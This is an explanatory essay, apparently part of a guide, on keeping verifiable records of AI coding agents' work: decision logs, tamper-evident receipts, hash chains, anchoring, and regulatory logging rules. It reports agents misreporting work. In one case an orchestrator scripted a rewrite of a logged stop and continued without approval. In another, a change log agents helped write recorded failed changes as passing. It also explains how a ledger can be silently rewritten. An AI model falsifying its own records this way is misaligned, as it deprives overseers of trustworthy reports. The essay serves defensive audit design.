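| Auditor's question | What GitHub shows | What it can't show | What else to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
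| Who approved the change? | The reviewer's account and the time | Whether a person decided | An approval from an account no agent can use |
| Was the approved version the one merged? | The commit named in the review | Whether an approval of a combined change covers its parts | The destination branch of every merge |
| Did the tests pass first? | The run's commit, times and result | What the test contained on that day | The list of checks for each period |
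| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Earlier settings | Every change to the settings, with who made it and why |
| Who merged it? | The merging account | Whether a script or an agent did it, and on whose instruction | The session that merged and its instruction |

Bashi AI's GitHub plan didn't give Manji access to the organisation's audit log, so the history of its protection settings had to come from agents' transcripts and from a change log that agents had helped to write and that recorded four failed changes as passing. A lone developer on a cheap plan may well lack the same access and would need to save the settings regularly.

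Manji expects an auditor to sample changes that reached production. By October 16, 43 of the 71 merges that relied on approvals submitted by sessions had reached production, and the auditor would probably read those approvals as the technical lead's. Manji plans to disclose the practice in the system description the company gives its auditor. Manji also proposes backing each approval with a record that a person with authority owned the decision, which is sensible, but it is too late to make one for the 71 merges. The emergency merges need separate treatment because, under CC8.1, an approval given afterwards under a recorded emergency procedure is a different finding from no approval, and four merges had no approval.

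No auditor has assessed any of this. The study covers one startup and one repository, and the enforced period lasted two weeks. Manji ran the agents, held the administrator rights, chose which incidents to describe and wrote the paper with Claude's help. But the results are unflattering to Manji, and anyone with access to the repository could rerun the merge check.

### Making a human answer for the code

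Some projects hold a person responsible without trying to prove what that person read. In Linux, for example, the human submitter takes responsibility by adding a "Signed-off-by" line. Under the current kernel documentation, agents that look for bugs may write a fix and prepare a report, but they must leave the result for the human to review and must never send anything themselves.

The Linux kernel's developers also tried labels. An earlier version of their documentation asked contributors who had used an AI tool to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and the model version. On October 8, 2026, about 30 leading kernel developers met in Prague and agreed to drop the label. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) reports that only 1,884 of 18,533 changes in the latest development cycle carried it, about 10%, while one maintainer guessed that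 about 90% of contributors use language models. Some contributors had never read the rule, and others kept quiet because they feared a backlash. Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, said that contributors should understand what they submit, whatever tools they used.

Bashi AI's labels were just as patchy. Only 229 of its 786 merged pull requests carried an explicit agent marker, while Manji's fuller analysis connected 657 with agents. Whether a change had a marker depended on how the session worked. When people or agents add labels voluntarily, a label is weak evidence that an agent was involved, and a missing label is no evidence that a person worked alone.

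Hackaday's *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (2026) calls the kernel's approach an interesting experiment, because most open-source projects have banned or sharply restricted code from language models. The kernel can probably take this risk because a patch the contributor has signed off still goes to a maintainer, who is a different person and can refuse it.

The sign-off can be forged too, because it is a line of text that an agent committing under the person's name could add despite the ban. The reset-link project could copy the rule, but the person would have to add the line where no agent can, for instance in the approval sent from the phone. The line would then commit the person to answering for the change and its effects, such as customers finding the next morning that their link has expired.

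## The decision log: what to record and who writes it

The decision log records the reasoning behind a change. The sign-off on the reset-link change shows who answers for it, but not why old links lost their remaining hours. Without that explanation, a new developer or agent might notice complaints about expired links a year later and restore the 24 hours, not knowing that someone had considered and rejected that option.

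### From architecture records to agent logs

Many of these logs follow the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard proposed in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). Nygard was thinking of a newcomer who finds a puzzling decision with no explanation. The newcomer can accept it blindly, which is a mistake if circumstances have changed, or reverse it blindly, which may undo something important.

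Nygard's record is a one- or two-page text file about a single decision, stored with the code. It has a title, the context, the decision, its status and its consequences, including unwelcome ones. If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded. When Nygard described the format, the evidence for it was a few months' use on a few projects and favourable comments from six to ten developers.

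*Architecture Decision Record* (2026) advises teams never to edit an accepted record, but to write a new one and link the two. It also recommends listing the serious alternatives, the team's confidence in the decision and any changes that should make the team reconsider. Microsoft's *Design Decision Log* adds a summary table and suggests discussing each proposed record in a pull request before merging it.

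*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) describes a 90-minute discussion among 22 conference participants in July 2026. Several said that AI drafts their decision records, but insisted that people must still supply the judgment behind each decision. They also use the records as agents' memory between sessions. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) calls a decision record the most valuable standard file for work with agents, because neither code nor tests show why someone chose a particular implementation. It is also the rarest of these files in research software.

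### What an entry should hold

Nygard's format suits a team that makes its own decisions and can revise them. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) points out that the format has no field for who had the authority to decide, how far the decision extends or how to challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions for a decision record by asking what a reader could no longer do if one answer were missing. The fields below combine some of those questions with the rejected options and review trigger from Abdo and Brom's decision record.

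| Field | Problem if it is missing | In the reset-link log |
|---|---|---|
| Decider | Nobody knows whether a person settled the question | The accountable person |
| Proposing agent | Nobody can find the session whose assumptions shaped the proposal | The designer |
| Evidence seen | Nobody knows what the person had read | The plan and the audit report |
| Rejected options | A later agent proposes one of them again | Old links keep their 24 hours |
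| Scope | Someone stretches the decision to cover another change | Two files, and not the merge |
| Conditions | The decision outlives the facts it depended on | The code works out a link's age at the click |
| Review trigger | Nobody reconsiders the decision | A rise in support requests about expired links |

Each entry should hold one decision, because nobody can cleanly supersede half an entry. Agents seem to find this hard. Abdo and Brom's auditor reported eight blocking findings on decision records, and seven of them concerned a record that held two decisions.

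When a record is written also matters, because a reader can't tell an accurate explanation written a week later from an excuse. Brandes borrows a rule from administrative law, under which courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave when it acted. One of Brandes's checks therefore flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision.

Software can check only part of a decision record. Brandes made 164 copies of three invented records, put one defect in each copy, and ran them through a program that checks a record's structure. It caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, which had defects such as empty fields or a reference to evidence that the record didn't list. Further checks can catch those defects too, but no program can tell from the record alone whether it is true. An entry such as "Reason: improves security" would pass every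 check but explain very little.

People also leave these fields out. Brandes examined 25 statements, published under an EU law, in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. The free text in only two addressed why the case was unclear, what the decision depended on, whether anyone could repeat it or how to challenge it. A language model did the initial coding and Brandes checked it, so the count is approximate.

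### A log for the reset link

The full log for the password-reset change could look like this:

```
DECISION LOG: password-reset links, 2 December 2026

Entry 1 in the log, a request at 09:10, records that the accountable person decided reset links should last 1 hour instead of 24, because a thief who gets into an old mailbox will then find fewer working links.

2  09:40  LINKS SENT BEFORE THE CHANGE GOES LIVE
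   Raised by    auditor, in its report on plan version 1
   Decided by   the accountable person
   Decision     Old links follow the 1-hour limit as soon as the
                change goes live.
   Rejected     Old links keep their 24-hour limit. This would leave
                the risk in place for another day.
   Holds while  link_is_valid() calculates a link's age when someone
                clicks it.
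   Review if    support gets more than 20 requests a week about
                expired links.

3  10:05  PLAN APPROVED
   Proposed by  designer, plan version 2
   Decided by   the accountable person
   Seen         the plan and the audit report
   Scope        auth/reset.py and tests/test_reset.py
   Not covered  merging, production
   Approval     record 18

4  11:20  DEVIATION
   Reported by  executor, which stopped work
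   Problem      The plan assumed that the tests' shared clock could be
                set to a chosen minute. It can't, and changing it would
                need a third file.
   Decided by   the accountable person
   Decision     Put a fixed clock inside tests/test_reset.py.
   Scope        unchanged, so record 18 still applies

5  14:05  MERGE APPROVED
   Proposed by  executor, commit 7d2a
   Decided by   the accountable person
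   Seen         the whole diff, and the tests that passed at 14:02
   Not covered  production
   Approval     record 19

6  15:30  LIVE AND CLOSED
   Decided by   the accountable person
   Approval     record 20
   Open item    The reset email doesn't mention the 1-hour limit.
   Owner        the accountable person, by 9 December
```

Entry 4 records why the test file contains a clock that was not in the plan. The approval numbers point to the records that the write gate reads. If the person restores the 24 hours in March, a seventh entry will supersede the first two, which stay in the log.

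### Where to keep the log

Projects that work with agents keep decisions in several places.

| Place | Who writes there | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Squad's shared decision file | Agents, through an inbox, and people directly | It grows until it crowds the agents' working memory |
| Status fields and execution logs | The orchestrator, in Abdo and Brom's workflow | The orchestrator reports on its own conduct |
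| Commit messages | Whoever makes the commit, often the executor | A rejected change leaves no commit |
| Session transcripts | The harness | Claude Code deletes most of them after about 30 days |

At first, all of Squad's agents could add directly to its shared file, decisions.md, and Microsoft reports that near-simultaneous writes corrupted it. Git didn't always flag a conflict, because each agent's version looked valid on its own. Each agent now puts its decision in a separate file in an inbox folder, and an agent called the Scribe merges the files into decisions.md.

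According to Squad's *Memory System*, the Scribe also removes overlapping entries. Any instruction from the person containing "always" or "never" goes straight into the shared file. This is convenient, but a remark typed in frustration, such as "never touch the login code again", could become a standing rule for the whole team. People can also edit the file directly, so it is more a current rulebook than a history, although Git keeps earlier versions.

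Abdo and Brom record approval and progress separately. Each design document has a status field, which the agent may change only after the person approves the document in words. The execution log has rows for checks, resumptions, departures from the plan and problems that an agent noticed but did not act on. Departures accounted for 154 rows across their nine features.

Stetsenko (2026), in *Lore*, proposes using commit messages, which every Git project already has. The reasoning goes into trailers, labelled lines at the end of a message that Git can search. For the reset link, the message could be:

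```
Reduce the risk from reset links left in old mailboxes

Constraint: A link's age must be worked out at the click
Rejected: Old links keep 24 hours | leaves the risk for another day
Directive: Add no exception for older links without a new decision
Tested: Links 59 and 61 minutes old, with a fixed clock
Not-tested: Delays on slow mail servers
```

An agent about to edit auth/reset.py could look up the file's history and find the rejected option next to the code it affected. But if the person had rejected the whole change, there would be no commit to record the reason in. Stetsenko concedes that separate records work better for decisions that span many changes. The proposal has no results yet, only a plan to compare two teams over six months.

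Session transcripts contain the most detail but make a poor log. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code deletes them after 30 days by default, though users can change this limit. Sessions from its desktop app stay until the user sets a limit. Keeping transcripts for years is risky because they are unencrypted and include any password that a tool printed.

a4al6a, in *The Relay Method*, keeps the messages between agents instead. Each message is a file and a line in a ledger, with the ID of the message it answers, so a reader can trace a commit back to the owner's first request. The account includes no measurements.

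For a small project, a text file in the repository seems best for the decision log, with the entry numbers repeated in the commit message. No executor's scope declaration should include the file.

### Why the writer matters

Abdo and Brom ordered their orchestrator to undo the unapproved figure replacement. This changed a file outside any task, so the orchestrator logged a stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change that entry to "yes, continued", but the script targeted the wrong row and the stop remained in the log. The orchestrator carried on anyway and checked the next block of tasks four minutes later, with no message from Abdo or Brom in between.

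If the script had found the right row, the log would have shown a clean check. Abdo and Brom could reconstruct the episode partly because the session's transcript also survived. A log kept by the party it describes may be honest and accurate, but readers can't confirm that from the log alone.

People can also alter records. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them. An accountable person who writes the log alone could do the same.

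Careful reading doesn't reliably catch errors in a record. In *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026), five harnesses ran fourteen programming tasks, and three models then read the records. The models identified the fault the agent was fixing in 74% to 91% of runs. But when the researchers changed one detail in each of 115 records, the models often missed the change.

| Reader | Altered records called altered | Untouched records called altered |
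|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| People, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations largely because it distrusted so many records.

A log can also be incomplete without anyone tampering with it. One of the harnesses, SWE-agent, accepts only one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, the harness rejects the reply and records neither the reply nor the rejection. For this reason or a similar one, 19 of its 28 records in one set of runs were missing tool calls the model had made. A second record kept outside the harness showed the gaps. Comparing the two records also exposed 64 of 66 deliberate alterations in that set and raised no false alarms on 84 untouched records.

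*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) explains how claims about agents depend on who writes the records. Suppose the accountable person states that a person approved every change under auth/. To check this, an auditor needs to know the rule, the period, which records would settle the question and who writes them. If the agents write all the records, they could have left out an unapproved change, so the records can't support the claim. The claim is easier to disprove, because one merge without an approval is enough, provided the approval records are complete.

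For the reset-link project, a program could compare the log with GitHub's list of merges, which the agents don't write. The log is incomplete if it omits a merge on that list, and wrong if it records a merge that isn't there.

The work of writing the log can therefore be divided. The harness can fill in times, file names, test results and approval numbers. The designer can draft the reasons and rejected options, which the person reads before approving. The executor and the auditor can submit notes through an inbox like Squad's, but a program should add them to the log, and no agent, including the orchestrator, should be able to change an existing entry. The reliability of the reasons still depends on how carefully the person reads them.

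### Resuming work and acting on notes

Logs were most useful to Abdo and Brom when work stopped and started again. One book revision took eight rounds over fifteen days, and a video-analysis program took nine over six days. In three projects, a session's conversation grew too long and continued from an automatic summary. Work then resumed from the ticked-off tasks, the status fields and the execution log. If the reset-link session crashed after entry 4, a new executor could see that the plan was approved, the clock question was answered and nobody had approved a merge.

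Lessons also carried over between features. When Abdo and Brom closed one feature, the workflow proposed eight notes for the project's permanent memory. They accepted three and refused five, and the documents for the next feature cited the accepted notes. The workflow asked about each note separately, which probably kept the memory short.

Resuming work depends on someone keeping the status up to date. In another book project, the status in the log is still "in execution" although no work is under way. Under the rules, the next session is supposed to close such a round with the user, but a later session only asked where the work had stopped.

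A log can also record a conclusion without enough evidence to check it. The orchestrators saved only 38 of the file lists behind their 247 checks for undeclared changes, so nobody can recompute the individual checks. The "Seen" lines in the reset-link log should name files that will still exist later, such as a particular version of the plan.

The most common failure is probably that nobody reads the notes, as happened with the two figures that an executor reported in four tasks. The number of notes may be part of the reason, since one feature produced 138 for 28 finished tasks.

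GitLab's *Decision log* (2026) describes one remedy, in which each entry is either pending or decided, and assigning a pending decision to someone adds it to their to-do list. GitLab was still working out the design in April 2026. Entry 6 of the reset-link log applies the same idea by giving the sentence missing from the email an owner and a date. A project could also require every note to have an owner or a stated reason for dropping it before a task can close. It could combine repeated notes into one with a count, so that four reports of the same defect look more urgent than one.

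### Old decisions that mislead later agents

A log entry that was accurate when written can be harmful a year later. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, tested this with the files of project rules that coding agents read at the start of each session. They built 40 small Python projects in which the file specified one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, a file might require Python's print command for messages when the code had moved to a logging system. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project.

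| | Choices that followed the old file | Choices that followed the code |
|---|---|---|
| No extra instruction | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| One sentence giving the code precedence | Not stated | 91.4% |

Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs without the extra sentence and still mostly followed the file. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

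Xu and Wu attribute this to how the two sources reach the model. The harness presents the file as instructions, but the code arrives as tool output. Developers train models to rank tool output below instructions so that malicious text in a web page or file can't redirect them. An outdated line in the rules therefore outranks the code it once described. The extra sentence works because it is also an instruction.

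In all 40 projects the file was out of date and the code was right, so Xu and Wu didn't test how the sentence works when the file is right and the code is wrong. If someone accidentally changed the reset link's lifetime to 7 hours, an agent that always prefers the code would treat that as correct and report the log's 1 hour as the mistake.

Their results also may not carry over fully to decision logs. They tested files that the harness inserts as instructions, whereas a Squad agent is prompted to open decisions.md itself. It is unknown how strongly an agent follows an outdated decision in a file it opens this way.

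Archiving old entries gives agents less to read, but it can also remove information they need. Squad moves old decisions to an archive that agents don't load. Microsoft reports that a stricter loading policy cut the text agents read by about 55% in a benchmark without losing any facts they needed, though the original text was only about 3,500 bytes. Microsoft also warns that a summary can drop the one reason that made a decision safe, leading the next agent to make a change that looks sensible but is based on incomplete information. If entry 2 of the reset-link log were archived, an agent could propose the 24-hour exception again.

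Another approach is to store each claim with the evidence needed to check it. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) shows a memory entry that contains a fact, the lines of code that support it and the reason it matters. An agent can read those lines to check whether the fact is still true.

Xu and Wu distinguish rules, such as running the tests before each commit, from descriptions of the code, which an agent can check against the code. The reset-link log contains both. "Reset links last 1 hour" is a rule, so if the code sets a different lifetime, the agent should stop and ask the person. "link_is_valid() works out a link's age at the click" is a description. If the code no longer does that, the agent should trust the code and report that entry 2 needs review. Xu and Wu suggest training models to make this distinction but haven't tested the idea. For now, separate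 "Decision" and "Holds while" fields at least show an agent which kind of statement it is reading.

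## Receipts: checkable records of what was done

A receipt holds facts, such as a file's digest, an approval number or a test result, that a program can compare with something else. Reasons go in the decision log. The harness writes a receipt each time an agent takes an action that needs permission. The executor shouldn't write its own receipts. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) has the harness write every record to a store that the agent can't modify, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted.

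### The fields of a receipt

Once the accountable person had settled the question about the test clock, the executor wrote the two tests and then changed the link's lifetime. That second edit could leave this receipt, with invented digests as before:

```
RECEIPT 2
  Agent instance   executor, session 5e1c, started for task 1
  Approval         record 18, rules version 6
  Command          edit auth/reset.py
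  Digest before    5be0...71
  Digest after     a93d...0c
  Result           file written
  Time             2026-12-02 11:41:07 UTC
  Previous record  3fa8...d2
```

The receipt identifies the agent by session rather than by role, because every task starts a new executor and the name "executor" would fit all of them. A checker can use the approval number to look up record 18 and confirm that it covered this file. Anyone with the repository can recompute the two digests. These also connect receipts to each other, because the digest after one edit to a file should match the digest before the next. If it doesn't, something changed the file in between without leaving a receipt, perhaps the person correcting a typo by hand.

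FedRAMP's *Audit and Accountability (AU)* reproduces the logging controls from NIST's catalogue and marks which ones apply to cloud services that US agencies use. Control AU-3 requires a record to establish the type of event, its time, place, source and outcome, and the identity of anyone or anything involved. The receipt covers all of that. It also includes the approval number, which a checker needs to tell an authorised edit from an unauthorised one, and the previous record, which a checker needs to notice tampering.

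Writing receipts takes little time or storage. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, built a prototype that writes records for eight kinds of event, including tool calls, summaries of long conversations and writes to an agent's memory. For seven of the eight, the median time to write a record was between 12 and 23 millionths of a second. The records averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand fill about half a megabyte.

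Shah and Kathrotia also tested which events need a record. Half of their 240 simulated runs contained a planted fault, such as a user's rule that disappeared when the harness summarised the conversation. A log of tool calls alone revealed 16.7% of the faulty runs, while the full set of records revealed 98.3%, and neither produced a false alarm. Receipts for edits would show that an executor had added an exception for old reset links, but not that a summary had dropped the sentence forbidding one. Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults and designed the records to catch them, so the gap is probably smaller for faults that nobody anticipated.

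### A chain of five records

The field called "Previous record" turns a list of receipts into a hash chain. A hash function H is the kind of program that computes a digest. For record *i*, the harness computes

h_i = H(h_(i−1) followed by record i)

and stores the result beside the record. The first record has no predecessor, so its calculation starts from a fixed value, usually all zeros. Every record needs one standard form before hashing, since an extra space would change the result.

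The ledger for the password-reset change has five records. The last column shows what a checker would compute after somebody had edited record 3.

| Record | Event | Stored hash | Recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Executor edits tests/test_reset.py under approval 18 | 3fa8 | 3fa8 |
| 2 | Executor edits auth/reset.py under approval 18 | b716 | b716 |
| 3 | Harness runs tests/test_reset.py on commit 7d2a, and all tests pass | 09ce | e45a |
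| 4 | Gate releases the merge of 7d2a under approval 19 | 71d3 | 2c90 |
| 5 | Deployment program puts the change into production under approval 20 | f82b | 86e7 |

Suppose somebody changes "tests/test_reset.py" in record 3 to "tests/" to make it look as if the whole test suite had run. The checker starts from the zeros and works down. Records 1 and 2 match but record 3 doesn't, so the change was made there. The mismatch doesn't show who made the change, and recovering the original text would take a backup.

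A more careful culprit would also replace the stored hash of record 3 with e45a. Record 4 would then fail, because the harness computed record 4's hash from 09ce. To hide the edit, the culprit has to replace the last three hashes. Anyone can run the hash function, so the culprit can do this in a fraction of a second, and the whole ledger then passes.

Deleting the last record is easier still, because no other record depends on it. Without record 5, the other four still form a valid chain, and the ledger no longer shows the deployment. Only someone who had kept f82b elsewhere would notice that the ledger now ends in 71d3. A copy of the latest hash, stored where the person who altered the ledger can't change it, exposes both the deletion and the full rewrite.

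### Signatures, Merkle trees and outside anchoring

The chain is harder to rewrite if the harness also signs each hash. A program computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Someone who edits record 3 without the private key can't sign the replacement hashes. The executor must not be able to read that key, for the same reason that it doesn't hold the merge token.

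Signatures still don't reveal a missing last record. They also offer little protection against tampering by whoever runs the machine, who in this arrangement is the accountable person. Shah and Kathrotia exclude an operator who can rewrite the store from their threat model. An outside auditor of a one-person project has to consider that case, because the operator is the person under audit.

Anchoring deals with this by sending the latest hash to a place where the ledger's owner can't change it. *An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) mentions timestamping services, public transparency logs and blockchains as possible places. An anchor is evidence that a record existed by the time of anchoring. It doesn't establish when the event took place, and it doesn't protect records added since. If the project anchored at midnight, someone could delete the 15:30 deployment record at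 16:00 without leaving a trace. Anchoring more often shortens that window, but it costs more and gives outsiders more information about when the team works. A lone developer could start with something cruder, such as emailing the latest hash to a client every evening.

A busy project can anchor many records at once with a Merkle tree, which combines their hashes in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. For the first four records:

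```
a = H(record 1)    b = H(record 2)    c = H(record 3)    d = H(record 4)

left  = H(a followed by b)
right = H(c followed by d)
root  = H(left followed by right)
```

To show an auditor that record 3 belongs to the tree, the project hands over record 3, d and left. The auditor computes c, then right, then the root, and compares it with the anchored root. With 1,024 records, the proof needs only ten hashes. A plain chain would also require the auditor to have every record after record 3, which is awkward if the ledger covers confidential work.

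Shah and Kathrotia describe the Agent Flight Recorder, a system that chains records, groups them into Merkle trees and can publish the roots on a public ledger. In tests on synthetic work, it detected edits, deletions, reordering and forks, where a ledger splits into two versions.

### AgentBound: redoing the decision later

An intact receipt shows that approval 19 preceded the merge, but an auditor may also want to know whether the rules were applied correctly. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, June 2026) proposes a design for this called AgentBound, which checks each action against three sources of rules. Delegated authority limits what the agent may access. A "constitution", signed by the agent's owner, describes how the agent should behave and when it must ask. A contract for the outside system describes what the action does there and whether anyone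 can undo it. If the three give different verdicts, AgentBound applies the strictest.

Applied to the merge of commit 7d2a, a receipt would go through these steps:

1. The executor requests the merge.
2. The AgentBound service evaluates the request. Delegated authority permits it, but the constitution requires review for anything under auth/, so the verdict is "review" and the person has to approve.
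3. The service builds a receipt with the action, the version of each set of rules, the separate verdicts and the final one.
4. The executor signs the receipt. The service then signs all of it, including the executor's signature, so nobody can later alter the request or the verdict without breaking the second signature.
5. The service adds the receipt to a ledger.
6. Months later, an auditor checks both signatures, fetches the old rules named in the receipt and runs the evaluation again. It should produce "review" again.

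The last step, which Kaul and colleagues call replay, requires keeping the old rules. If the person overwrote version 6 of the project's rules when writing version 7, the auditor couldn't run version 6 again. Replay also requires an evaluation that always gives the same result for the same input. A language model's verdict wouldn't qualify, given how often Jing's models gave contradictory answers on identical cases.

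AgentBound's receipts record decisions rather than results. In Kaul and colleagues' example, an advertising agent asks to launch a campaign, and the receipt ends with the verdict "review" and a requirement for human approval. The receipt has no field for whether the campaign launched. The password-reset project would need this kind of receipt for the merge approval, and one like receipt 2, with digests and a result, for each edit.

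The design assumes that nobody steals the signing keys and that no agent can reach the outside system except through the service. Kaul and colleagues specify a benchmark for testing the design but haven't reported any results, so the design's error rate and speed are unknown.

### Producing evidence and judging it

Under AgentBound, the service that decides on an action also signs the evidence about that decision. Brömme, an independent researcher, argued in September that evidence is weaker when the working agents, the logging, the keys and the audit share one trust domain. In Brömme's model, one part of the organisation does the work, and another captures events, marks the relevant ones, looks for gaps and anchors the hashes. An audit function, which reports separately, compares the records with the rules.

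The auditor's conclusion is then also a record that somebody may need to check. "Commit 7d2a had an approval before it merged" is a claim about particular records under a particular version of the rules. Brömme wants the finding to identify those records and that version, along with the model and prompt that produced the finding. A later reader who gets a different answer can work out whether the rules or the auditor changed.

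A faulty auditing agent could still produce a finding that is properly signed and anchored but misrepresents the records. Brömme recommends separate keys for the auditor, a separate path for its output and regular human checks of a sample of findings. Brömme leaves open whether keeping evidence about the audit itself would help or would only raise the same problem for that evidence.

A single developer has no second department, but Brömme suggests substitutes such as separate keys, outside audit services and observers with read-only access. The password-reset project could easily set up separate keys and read-only observers. Brömme hasn't tested this conceptual model on a working system.

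Software supply-chain security has a more established version of the same split. SLSA's *Source* is part of a public specification, Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, for judging how much to trust the way a piece of software came about. The source-code rules are no longer a draft, since SLSA 1.2 is a full release. They distinguish source provenance, the evidence that the hosting system records as a branch changes, from a verification summary, in which some authority gives its verdict on that evidence. The summary uses a format from in-toto, a framework for statements about software. For the reset-link commit, it would hold roughly this:

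```
Format          in-toto Statement, version 1
Subject         commit 7d2a, on branch main
Kind            SLSA verification summary, version 1
Verifier        the service that examined the evidence
Time verified   2026-12-02 14:12 UTC
Policy          source policy, version 6
Result          PASSED
Levels          SLSA_SOURCE_LEVEL_3
```

Unlike Receipt 2, which covers one edit, this statement covers a whole version of the code and the history that led to it. SLSA standardises the summary but leaves the form of the evidence to each hosting system, so receipts from an agent's harness could presumably be part of that evidence.

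The four levels require version control (1), reliable history and evidence (2), continuously enforced controls (3), and agreement by two trusted persons on every change to protected branches (4). SLSA defines a trusted person as a human, so one person with any number of agents can reach level 3 but not level 4. It allows exceptions for a "trusted robot", but only if nobody can unilaterally influence the robot's identity and code. An auditing agent whose instructions the developer writes would fail that condition.

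Level 3 also makes brief lapses visible. If a control is off when a change enters the branch, the project has to restart its claim of continuous enforcement from a later version. Bashi AI would have had to do this after it suspended its approval rule for ten seconds.

### Records lost and look-ups slowed

These methods protect records once they are in the ledger, but a record can also be lost before it gets there. Jing, whose gate stopped most disguised actions, also measured how reliably it kept records. The full system left a complete trail for every action it handled when actions ran one at a time, but some records disappeared without any error when several programs wrote to the ledger at once.

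| Programs writing at once | Records lost | Records lost after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.66% | 0% |
| 4 | 21.93% | 0% |
| 8 | 31.32% | 0% |

The ledger also contained 12 torn lines, which held only damaged records. Programs that read the ledger skipped such lines silently, so Jing recommends a separate check to count them.

To fix this, Jing added a lock that lets one program write at a time and made each write wait until the record is on disk. No records were lost in five repetitions at each setting, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. A hash chain needs a lock anyway, because two programs that both read 71d3 as the latest hash would each write their own record 5.

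If losses were random, all five receipts for the reset link would survive about 60% of the time with two writers and 15% of the time with eight (0.9034⁵ and 0.6868⁵). Real projects write less often than a stress test, so their losses should be lower. But a developer with several sessions open still has several writers, and an auditor can't tell a lost receipt from an action that never happened.

Finding an approval also got slower as the ledger grew, because Jing's gate read the file from the beginning. Reading it backwards and stopping at the first match removed most of the delay for recent records.

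| Look-up in a ledger of 50,000 lines | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A new approval | 163.83 ms | 0.83 ms |
| The oldest record | 676 ms | 228 ms |

In a day-long test with mixed work, looking up a very old approval became about 30% slower after the change, and Jing warns that an attacker could exploit this to slow the gate down. Jing estimates that a system that rules on a few hundred actions a day reaches 50,000 log lines within a month or two. The project could keep an index of approvals, or start a new file each month that begins with the last hash of the old one.

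Some of the slowdown Jing first measured came from the measuring program, which itself read the whole ledger. Correcting the program cut the growth in delay from about 25 to 5 milliseconds per 10,000 lines, although the corrected run lasted only six hours. All measurements come from a single Windows machine.

### What a complete ledger leaves open

Brömme breaks each piece of evidence into an event, a property it supports, the mechanism behind it, the assumptions, the limits and the threat it addresses. For the approval of the merge, that gives:

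```
Event            approval 19, for the merge of commit 7d2a
Supports         somebody recorded an approval of exactly this commit
Mechanism        signed record, hash chain, nightly anchor
Assumes          no agent can use the person's key
Doesn't support  that the person read the diff, or was right to approve
Threat           someone later denies or alters the approval
```

Better cryptography wouldn't change the "Doesn't support" line. If the 1-hour limit turned out to be a mistake because customers' mail arrives late, every hash would still match. Like GitHub's approvals, a receipt doesn't show how carefully the person read the diff. The harness could record how long the diff was open, but that wouldn't prove the person read it.

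A ledger also can't show that nothing happened outside it. If the executor used a shell to copy the customer database to another server, and the harness records only file edits, the five receipts would look the same. Shah and Kathrotia consider unlogged side channels an open problem.

Brömme offers a partial measure, the share of expected events that left a valid record:

C = M ÷ N

Here N is the number of events the rules require, and M is the number of those with at least one valid record. The reset link should produce five events, so if the deployment receipt is missing, C is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. N must come from outside the ledger, for example from the approved task and GitHub's own list of merges. If the checker got N by counting the ledger's records, the missing deployment would be left out of N as well, and C would be 1. Even a correct value of 1 covers only the events somebody thought to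 expect. The copied database isn't one of them, and the sandbox guards against that by blocking the connection.

### Legal and regulatory duties to keep logs

Control AU-9 in NIST's catalogue requires an organisation to protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and to alert named people when it detects any of these. Optional enhancements add stricter measures. FedRAMP specifies which enhancements cloud providers must meet in each of three classes, B, C and D, and the number of required controls rises from B to D.

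| Measure | Required in |
|---|---|
| Basic protection and alerts (AU-9) | B, C and D |
| Only some privileged users manage logging | C and D |
| Storage on a physically separate system or component | D |
| Cryptographic protection of the records | D |
| Two people authorise moving or deleting records | None |
| Write-once hardware | None |

Even this government programme requires hash chains and signatures only for class D. Outside US government work, NIST's catalogue is mostly voluntary, although a customer's contract may require it. AU-9 forbids only unauthorised changes. A ledger that the executor can edit would fail the control, but the accountable person decides what is authorised and could give themselves permission to edit it. The enhancement that would prevent this needs a second person, and no class requires it.

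*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't require hashes, signatures or any other protection against editing. It sets minimum log contents only for certain biometric systems, and these contents include the identity of the people who verified a match.

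The rule won't apply until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and August 2, 2028 for products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists the earlier Annex III date as August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, cites delays in preparing the technical standards that companies need to comply.

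Most projects like the password-reset example probably fall outside Article 12, because using agents to write ordinary software doesn't by itself make that software a high-risk AI system. If the service used a model to rank job applicants, the article could apply, but its wording covers logs of the ranking system's operation and doesn't require receipts for the edits that built the system.

Even where Article 12 applies, ordinary logs may not be enough. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that in high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs and tool calls misses failures of delegation and oversight. A ledger of edits has the same gap if it omits what the person asked for and how they answered the auditor's objections.

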